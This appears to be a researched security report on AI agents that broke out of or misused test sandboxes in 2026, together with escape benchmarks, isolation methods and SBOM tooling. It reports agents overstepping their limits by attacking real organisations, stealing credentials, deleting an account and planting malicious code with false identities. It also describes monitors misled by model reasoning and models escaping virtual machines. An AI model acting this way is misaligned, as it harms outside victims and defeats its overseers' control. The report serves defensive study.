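On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. It found that Claude models had broken into real organisations. The test environment had an open internet connection, so the models, unlike OpenAI's agents, didn't need a flaw in a proxy, runtime or kernel. These cases are the strongest evidence that misconfiguration is a bigger threat to sandboxes than vulnerable dependencies.

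### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which spanned six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs searched.

All six runs used test environments from Irregular. In one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during an exercise that Irregular had set up. In all three, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

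Another incident covered four runs in which Irregular had given a fictional company the name of a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 found the website and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it did so after about 1,800 actions against the intended target had failed. The model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Across the four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

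In the remaining incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for a replacement, scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised the company as real. That may have been luck, since the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays from that point.

In September, Anthropic revised its July view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that the models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. For example, while the research model was trying to work out whether its internet connection was real, it treated 31% of its observations as signs of a real system. A separate copy of the model, which saw the same observations one at a time, treated 66%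 of them that way. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic had used an AI agent to speed up its July search of the records. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while assembling records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, and found a fourth incident among the runs.

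The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a mistake in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so. It tried seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrative rights and read one person's private information. The earliest incident Anthropic had reported in July was from April, so the open connection had existed about three months longer than the first review suggested.

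Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. These included all records from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and records from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, from training environments and from agents that other agents had started. A first scan selected the 9.2 million records (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were at least as severe.

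Finding all four again is a useful check on the method, but four cases are too few to show how many it would miss. AI reviewers can also be misled by a model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested another of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reviewer in the larger search did catch this incident. METR (2026) has also scanned its own tests and initially found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

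### Why the rate doesn't apply elsewhere

The figure of one run in 23,500 is out of date, because the fourth incident adds a seventh run and the missed records add an unknown number of harmless ones. The runs also aren't independent, since four of the original six involved the same exercise and the same real website.

A bigger problem is that the 141,006 runs differed in how much reason the models had to look outside. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to the internet after failing against its intended target or losing access to it. If, to use an invented split, 140,000 runs had working targets that kept the models busy, the six runs would all have come from the other 1,006, a rate of about one in 170. A developer whose agents often face impossible tasks should expect a rate closer to that than to six in 141,006.

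In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its tests had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. That is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. AISI's count includes failed attempts, which explains part of the gap. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, the agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

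In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to create a malicious dependency by adding malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. An open connection in one organisation's sandbox had thus threatened other people's software supply chains.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. The network worked as AISI had configured it, so the mistake was in what AISI chose to allow. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent think the task had no permitted solution, but agents misbehaved in correctly configured runs too.

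OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Anthropic's replays suggest that clearer instructions would have helped, though not reliably. An explicit ban stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking the real website. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Blocking the connection doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

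### Kimi K3 and a dispute over settings

Another case involved Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models. The US startup Frontier Security used it to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier expected the sandbox to prevent outside access, but the sandbox's settings allowed some outgoing traffic, including to GitHub. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the model downloaded the test's public repository and searched it for the answers, but didn't attack anyone.

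Frontier called this a leak in the sandbox. AISI rejected that description and said users are responsible for configuring Inspect. The two organisations disagree about who should have closed the connection, but neither describes a software flaw that Kimi K3 had to exploit. The case is therefore good evidence that settings can fail, but it only weakly supports the claim that Kimi K3 is unusually dangerous.

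### One supplier and three developers

Irregular's environment also affected two of Anthropic's competitors. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests. The cause was again a misconfiguration. The models had attacked a real website with the same name as their fictional target. OpenAI says the incident involved no zero-day.

On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The article also cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal systems. Meta declined to give NPR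 (2026) more details. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask for a full timeline and an explanation of the misconfiguration by 7 September.

Anthropic says that neither company knew the connection was open. But an unnamed source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if Irregular's staff enabled access for some tests and nobody checked whether it was also on for others.

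The extent of the network problem is also unclear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario, the one with the real company's name. But Anthropic says that its first three incidents each used a different scenario and that the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. The name explains why several models attacked the same website but not the other incidents, so the problem was probably wider than Irregular's summary suggests.

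An evaluation partner like Irregular is a supplier, just as JFrog is, because the developer relies on its work to confine an agent. Unlike JFrog, Irregular provides a running service as well as code. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Claude incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. A developer could keep every package on its own machines up to date and still be at risk from a partner's network settings. RAND's SL3 already calls for suppliers with access to meet the developer's own security standard, and Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

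When a package has a flaw, one public advisory can warn everyone who uses it. In this case the fault was in a service, and Irregular's customers made separate announcements over about a week. Irregular waited for them before publishing its own account. Another customer would have learned of the problem only if Irregular contacted it or if it recognised its own situation in Anthropic's report.

### Would better configuration have been enough?

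| Case | Route to the internet | Flaw in sandbox software needed? | Result outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models at Irregular, four incidents | Connection left open | No | Break-ins at real organisations |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Connection left open | No | Break-in at a real website |
| Meta model at Irregular | Connection left open | No | Break-in at an unnamed organisation |
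| AISI's tests | Access granted deliberately | No | Failed attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Settings allowed some traffic | No | Copied test answers |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Package proxy | Yes | Break-in at Hugging Face |

Most of these cases support the view that secure configuration and monitoring matter most. Anthropic says checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents, but warns that this may change as models become stronger.

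Checking the connections is the easier of the two measures. Irregular points out that records of hacking tests are full of attacks, most of them legitimate, and that the incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run. Filters made for ordinary customers don't solve this. Anthropic found that its own filters would have blocked all three July incidents, but they reacted to the prompt itself and so would have blocked the legitimate exercise too.

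An alarm for any contact with an outside address is simpler, because a sandbox meant to be offline should make none. Even at AISI, where agents were allowed online, general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The January incident at Irregular, by contrast, went unnoticed for more than six months.

However, the number of cases makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the first three rows of the table all involve one supplier's environment. If we count by the organisation that set up the network, three had failures without a software flaw (Irregular, AISI and Frontier Security) and one had a failure with a flaw (OpenAI). That is still a majority, but the sample is very small. Because the connections were open, the agents also had no need to attack the sandbox software, so these cases can't show whether the software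 would have withstood an attack.

OpenAI's case is the main counterexample to the misconfiguration argument. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a sandbox whose only route to the internet was the package proxy. A test for direct connections from the containers to outside addresses would have found none. The agents got out through a flaw in software they were allowed to use.

Configuration and monitoring also failed at OpenAI, since the proxy had wide internet access and nobody stopped the tests after the early warnings. The case therefore supports checking what each permitted service can reach, as well as what the agent can reach directly. It gives little support for prioritizing patching over configuration.

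Closing open connections is the better first step, since it would have stopped the incidents at Irregular and doesn't require knowing about hidden flaws. But agents that can't find an open connection have more reason to look for a flaw in the software they are allowed to use. If developers fix their network settings, there should be fewer escapes, and software flaws will probably cause a larger share of them.

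## Controlled tests of sandbox escape and stronger isolation

The agents at Irregular and AISI had no need to attack their sandboxes, so those cases reveal little about how well sandbox software withstands a model that tries to get out. SandboxEscapeBench, a public test from the University of Oxford and AISI released in March 2026, measures this by putting a model in a faulty container and telling it to escape.

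### Eighteen faulty containers

Marchand and colleagues built 18 scenarios, four involving orchestration software, eight the runtime and six the kernel. Each has a deliberate weakness of a kind security researchers had already documented. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. A model succeeds by reading a file that is in the virtual machine but outside the container.

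The model is given a command shell and told to escape the sandbox, but not told which weakness to look for. Nobody monitors it, so it doesn't have to be stealthy. One expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. Scenarios at levels 1 and 2 should take less than 30 minutes, and AISI estimates one to two hours for the hardest.

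Each model made five attempts at each scenario, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its attempts and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The large models had high success rates at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve misconfigurations. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved a scenario at level 4 or 5.

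GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, which Opus 4.5 never did, and used language typical of a refusal in about 46% of all its attempts. Its score therefore probably reflects willingness as well as ability, so developers shouldn't treat it as an upper limit on what the model could do.

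### Larger budgets and cheap attempts

Averaged over many different weaknesses, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A model that fails on one scenario with 100,000 tokens may still solve it with more.

Many attempts cost about $1 each. The 40% success rate is an average over different scenarios, so repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent 40% chances. A model could solve two scenarios in five every time and never solve the other three. If the chances were independent, five attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one escape for about $5. Repeated attempts help most when a model has roughly the right approach but sometimes makes a mistake.

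The low price also helps defenders. All 90 of a model's attempts would cost roughly $90, so a developer can afford to have a model attack a new container configuration before using it.

### Known flaws, and a few that nobody planted

Every scenario has a known solution, so the benchmark measures whether a model can recognise and exploit documented weaknesses, not whether it can discover new ones. Marchand and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5 at larger budgets.

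During development, models found four unintended ways out of the sandbox, which the designers then closed. Two relied on default login details in the outer virtual machine. Security researchers building a sandbox specifically to withstand escapes had left these openings, so developers working in a hurry probably leave more.

The scores went out of date quickly. Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. They compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5. That figure is probably the share of scenarios it solved at least once (10 of 18), since it succeeded in 49% of individual attempts. The larger budget accounts for some of the improvement, but the original test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

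Mythos Preview still failed 14 times, and its sandbox had crashed each time. The other new models also crashed many of their sandboxes, usually early in the attempt. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in real use and stop the agent from acting. This reasoning holds only if someone investigates the crash. At OpenAI, agents had controlled the package proxy for more than a week before their activity made it unavailable.

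### Tests from late 2026

Tests involving previously unknown vulnerabilities give a better idea of what newer models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware that includes finding zero-days. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

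On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the network as having stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 of its 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the other (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded.

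The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes also don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts about 5% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168, so about 60 runs would cost as much as the cheapest zero-day in RAND's survey.

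Zero Energy resembles what an agent would face after escaping into a developer's internal network, though it doesn't test the escape itself. The result makes it much riskier to assume that an escaped agent would still be far from the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

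Other tests measure whether models use these abilities without being told to. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's November results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may act differently in real use. AISI found the opposite trend in OpenAI's models, with GPT-6 Astra carrying out unapproved supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier models did. Developers therefore can't assume that more capable models will behave better.

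### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

An ordinary container adds little overhead because its programs use the host's kernel directly. Its security therefore depends on both the entire kernel and the runtime, and the kernel and runC flaws of 2025 and 2026 show that one or the other often fails. Marchand and colleagues cite NCSC guidance that treats a hypervisor as the minimum for strong isolation, with a restricted container inside the virtual machine.

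gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, known as a user-space kernel. It intercepts many of the container's system calls and handles them itself, so the container can use much less of the host's kernel directly. The Stack notes that an attacker might first have to take over gVisor and then exploit another flaw to reach the host. The trusted code is gVisor itself and the parts of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses.

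The extra step takes time. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in an early version of gVisor, and opening a file took 216 times as long. Programs that mainly calculate slow down little, but building software can slow down much more because it involves opening thousands of files. An early published flaw in gVisor, CVE-2018-19333, let a program interfere with other processes inside the sandbox but didn't let it escape.

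An ordinary virtual machine has its own kernel, but the host runs code to simulate many devices for it, such as displays and network cards. A microVM leaves most of these devices out. The best-known example is Amazon's Firecracker. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reports that a microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory, not counting its own kernel and programs. Both figures are Amazon's own measurements.

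Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. The model first exploited a recently disclosed kernel flaw, which crashed the computer. After the researcher installed the available updates, the model escaped using flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached that version of Linux. The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code, and the model escaped again with the help of several zero-days it had found. This last stage took about 12 hours.

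Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first was a crash. The researcher used an old version of Linux with some processor protections turned off, and ran the agent from the host, which a developer wouldn't do. Still, the last escape used previously unknown flaws in up-to-date virtual machine software, so these choices don't explain the whole result.

The same model couldn't escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes. This fits the idea that less code has fewer flaws to find. But it was one trial on one computer, and Trail of Bits thinks the model might have succeeded with more time. Firecracker has also had a published memory flaw, CVE-2019-18960, and like other virtual machines on Linux, it relies on part of the host's kernel.

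### Separate machines and no network

An agent on its own physical machine shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with anything valuable. The developer still has to trust the network equipment and the machine's firmware, where changes can survive erasing the disks. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that a changed setting in the firmware of a rented IBM server remained after the server went back to the provider. The main cost is hardware that sits unused when the agent is idle.

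None of these methods controls what an agent can reach over the network. Cutting off network access does, unless a permitted service can pass traffic outside, as OpenAI's package proxy did. The isolation then depends on the firewalls, the cloud provider's network settings and any remaining internal services.

| Method | What the developer must trust | Overhead or cost | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|
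| Ordinary container | The host's kernel and the runtime | Very little | Many, in both the kernel and the runtime |
| gVisor | gVisor and part of the host's kernel | Slower system calls and file access | An early flaw that didn't allow escape |
| Ordinary virtual machine | The hypervisor, many simulated devices and part of the host's kernel | Memory for a second kernel | GPT-5.6-Cyber's escapes |
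| MicroVM | The hypervisor, a few simulated devices and part of the host's kernel | Under 125 ms to start Firecracker | A memory flaw in 2019 and host crashes in 2026 |
| Separate machine | Firmware and network equipment | Dedicated hardware | Firmware changes that survived a change of user |
| No network | Firewalls, network settings and internal services | No live web access or new packages | OpenAI's configuration error in September 2026 |

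Companies sometimes report that nobody has escaped from their sandboxes, but this is strong evidence of isolation only if someone tried hard to escape. Modal said that its isolation held during the Hugging Face attack, but the agents already had root in a customer's container with internet access and may have had no reason to break out. Anthropic used automated monitors to search recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It also found misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The search is useful evidence about past behaviour, but most of those models weren't trying to escape.

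### What confidential computing adds

Sandboxes protect the host from the code inside them, while confidential computing protects code and data from the host. Developers usually encrypt weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the host's kernel can then read them from memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine and prevents the host from reading it. Some GPUs offer similar protection.

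Before releasing the key to the weights, the developer also needs to know that the right software is running. The processor produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it started. A key server checks the attestation and releases the key only if the software matches an approved version.

This would help against an attacker who escapes from a container through the kernel or Nvidia's Container Toolkit, because root on the host would no longer be enough to read the weights. It would not help against an attacker who exploits a faulty image decoder inside the protected virtual machine, because code running there can read the decrypted weights. Encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU also takes time, so the slowdown depends on how much data moves.

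Attackers with physical access are a further problem. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker can forge attestations that make a key server trust an unprotected machine. An agent that escapes its sandbox can't attach equipment to a server, so confidential computing is a stronger defence against agents than against a state with someone inside the data centre.

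### OpenAI's changes after July

OpenAI began by removing the routes its agents had used. It moved the agents to microVMs, removed Artifactory, and initially blocked all outgoing traffic. The plan in its technical report goes further and assumes that an attacker may take over a whole cluster.

High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The rules cover indirect as well as direct internet access, which addresses the gap the proxy had created. OpenAI also said it would isolate, restrict or replace the remaining shared services and prevent workloads from changing their own network limits. As the earlier calculation with three barriers showed, two layers help only if they fail independently, so it matters whether the same administrator accounts control both.

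The new controls failed, at least partly, within two months. On 20 September, an internal research model got limited internet access through a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected the access but the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It was still introducing the August plan when the incident happened, so the incident doesn't show that the finished design would fail. But the model again got out through a supporting service that the sandbox needed to work.

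OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training environments and a large test in which the company's strongest models attacked them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) adds that they exploited software vulnerabilities in the process. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

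In August, OpenAI still planned to let some research work fetch live web pages case by case. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that by October the company had decided to end internet access during frontier model training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* restated this approach on 18 November. The company considers it the most responsible choice given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

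OpenAI acknowledges that it can't guarantee these barriers will hold against a more capable model, and its models keep testing them. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whereas in July responders took hours to begin stopping the tests. The servers that run the models enforce the stop, so it doesn't depend on each research project having a working off switch. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output.

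### Anthropic's changes and its rules for partners

Anthropic's default block on outgoing traffic hadn't protected tests run on a partner's machines. In August, Anthropic said it had moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that monitors each test in real time. If a model tries aggressively to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

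Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must commit to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Testers must check this before every evaluation. They should also let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Ideally, this happens inside a second sandbox, as in SandboxEscapeBench.

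Other rules address why models looked outside. Testers must confirm that each task is solvable and state the permitted targets and actions in the prompt. They should forbid the model from using the internet rather than tell it that there is no internet, as Irregular's prompts did. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and stop the exercise if the model exceeds its limits.

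The rules would have addressed nearly everything that went wrong at Irregular. They allow exceptions for tests that need internet access, in which case Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably stop a run that goes too far. The rules don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. At the end of August, partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cybersecurity safeguards, were still waiting for their own rules.

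AISI announced on 1 October that it had changed the security of its own evaluations and that some work remained. In April, it had found that an agent in one of its sandboxes could identify the institute by name and work out who was operating it, despite measures to prevent this. An agent can use such information to tell whether it is in a test, even if it can't leave the sandbox.

### Which changes have tests behind them

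The evidence on microVMs is the most direct, but it is mixed. Firecracker withstood GPT-5.6-Cyber in Trail of Bits' trial, but OpenAI's stronger models escaped from hardened virtual machines in October. In the same exercise, OpenAI found new ways through its network controls. Developers should therefore expect these measures to make escapes rarer and slower, but they still need monitoring and a fast way to stop a run. The October test is more informative than a claim of zero escapes because OpenAI reported its own failures, although OpenAI also designed the test and chose what to publish.

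Anthropic's replays and the message board at OpenAI also provide some support for the rules about prompts and impossible tasks. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. These measures cost almost nothing, but they depend on the model's cooperation, so they can't replace a closed connection.

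The evidence on blocking outgoing traffic by default comes mainly from the incidents at Irregular and OpenAI. These incidents don't show how often a default block fails because someone later adds an exception.

The clearest drawback for researchers is lost time. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Researchers lost another 11 days to the September failure. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some remained closed at the end of August. Its wider security programme, which began before the incidents, took about 150 product engineers away from their usual work and stopped most new features.

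Even after the pauses end, researchers working without a package proxy or live web access have to anticipate what an agent will need and supply it in advance. If they forget something, the task may become impossible, and the agent may start looking for a way out of the sandbox. An offline sandbox therefore needs more careful preparation than one with a connection, as well as stronger isolation.

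## How well inventories, signatures and patching work

Even a sandbox with no network connection runs on other people's software, and so does every server that holds weights. Developers therefore need to know which components they run and to replace faulty ones quickly. The standard tool for tracking components is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains.

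### What an SBOM contains

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 partner agencies co-wrote, lists 17 fields, up from seven in the 2021 version. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, relationship to other components, content hash, and the method for computing that hash. A content hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so it changes whenever the file does. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, with which tool and at what stage.

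A tool can generate an SBOM before or after the software is built. Before the build, it usually reads a manifest, which lists the packages developers want, or a lockfile, which gives the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. After the build, it examines the finished program or container image. The first method misses anything added later, and the second may not recognise code compiled into a larger file.

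A scanner can then look up each identifier and version in vulnerability databases, as it does for the packages in a container image. A supplier can also publish a machine-readable statement on whether a flaw affects its product, so customers don't have to investigate flaws in functions the product never uses.

### A decoder that the inventory misses

Suppose a vLLM server has two copies of FFmpeg, one that came with the operating system and one compiled into OpenCV, and its operator searched the software inventory for FFmpeg when Google published the decoder flaw in September 2025. Which copies the search would find depends on whether the inventory lists operating system packages and libraries compiled into other packages.

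| Inventory | Components listed | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's direct dependencies | OpenCV and others | Nothing |
| All installed packages | OpenCV, the operating system's FFmpeg and others | One copy |
| Packages and the compiled code inside them | The same, plus the FFmpeg inside OpenCV | Both copies |

The second inventory may be the most misleading, because the operator updates the copy the search found and considers the problem solved, while vLLM still decodes videos with the other copy.

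CISA asks for all components, including transitive dependencies, and for separate entries when two copies differ. It says that if a component with a new flaw isn't listed in an SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them. In this example, only the third inventory would justify that conclusion.

Copied source code is even harder to inventory. CISA suggests listing it as if it were the developer's own version of the original project. That would have linked SGLang's faulty ZeroMQ code to vLLM's, but it works only if whoever copied the code remembers to record it.

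### How complete SBOMs are in practice

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 projects in October 2024 and repeated the experiment with newer versions a year later. In the first round, the average agreement between pairs of tools on which packages a project contained was 7.84% for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java.

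The averages exaggerate the problem somewhat because they include ScanCode, which never agreed with any other tool on more than about 3% of packages and which an operator could avoid. But even the best pair of tools agreed on only 63.9% of packages, on Java projects. Agreement was lowest for C and C++, the languages of FFmpeg and much of OpenCV, because these languages have weaker package managers for the tools to read.

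On average, the package lists from a newer version of a tool agreed only about half with those the tool had produced a year earlier. Switching between the two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, could also change the result. For C and C++ projects, GitHub's tool and Syft agreed on 32.41% of packages in SPDX but only 9.15% in CycloneDX.

Disagreement between tools doesn't show which one is right, so *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) checked three tools against fresh lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects.

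| Tool | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found | Packages found without a lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Nearly all for most JavaScript projects, 3.2% for Rust |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | None |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | None |

Much of the gap in JavaScript arises because Syft and Trivy leave out many development dependencies, which programmers use to build and test software but don't ship with it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished software needs and none of the 4,930 for development. Leaving them out is reasonable when the goal is to know what runs on a server, but less so when the concern is attacks on build systems, such as the one on LiteLLM in March 2026, which came through Trivy itself.

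An empty SBOM is more dangerous than a partial one, because a scanner that receives it will find no vulnerabilities. Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs when there was no lockfile. Smaller errors can also hide components. cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples". It detected libraries that developers had copied into a project only if the file name included a version number, and it gave those detections its lowest confidence rating.

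Missing details cause problems even when an SBOM lists the component. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically for 10,000 popular projects. None fully met the 2021 US minimum, because all lacked supplier information. That information matters little for finding flaws, but without a version number, a scanner can't distinguish a vulnerable copy from a fixed one. GitHub's SBOMs matched more known vulnerabilities than those of the other tools in nearly every language, though some matches may be wrong because version numbers were missing.

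*sbom-unifier* (2026) reports that no single SBOM tool fills in every field SPDX defines. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites a study in which attackers could manipulate some tools by exploiting differences in how programs read the same file. An attacker might use this to keep a component off the inventory.

The two studies that tested tools from late 2025 show that a well-chosen tool can produce a nearly complete inventory for a language with good lockfiles. They don't support CISA's broader claim, which it used to partly justify its new standard, that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate" thanks to better tools. Both studies looked at source code. A server's container image contains compiled code and software in several languages, so its inventory is probably harder to complete.

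### SBOMs for AI systems

An ordinary SBOM covers the software around a model but has no dedicated fields for how the model was made. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". These fall into seven groups and supplement the general minimum elements for SBOMs. The SBOM formats SPDX and CycloneDX also have fields for models and datasets.

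For each model, the list includes the producer, version, licence, a hash of the weights or other model files, and any earlier model it derives from. The entry on training describes the techniques and can link to documentation, but there is no separate field for the training code. The model's description includes the software libraries and frameworks it depends on. For each dataset, the list covers origin, collection methods, processing, sensitivity and a hash.

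The infrastructure group is the most relevant to the flaws in vLLM, runC and Nvidia's toolkit. It lists the firmware, libraries, frameworks and runtime environments that the system needs, which an SBOM for the application alone might omit. If a company learned that an open model contained malicious code, it could use the model entries to search for every product built on that model or on an adapted and renamed version of it.

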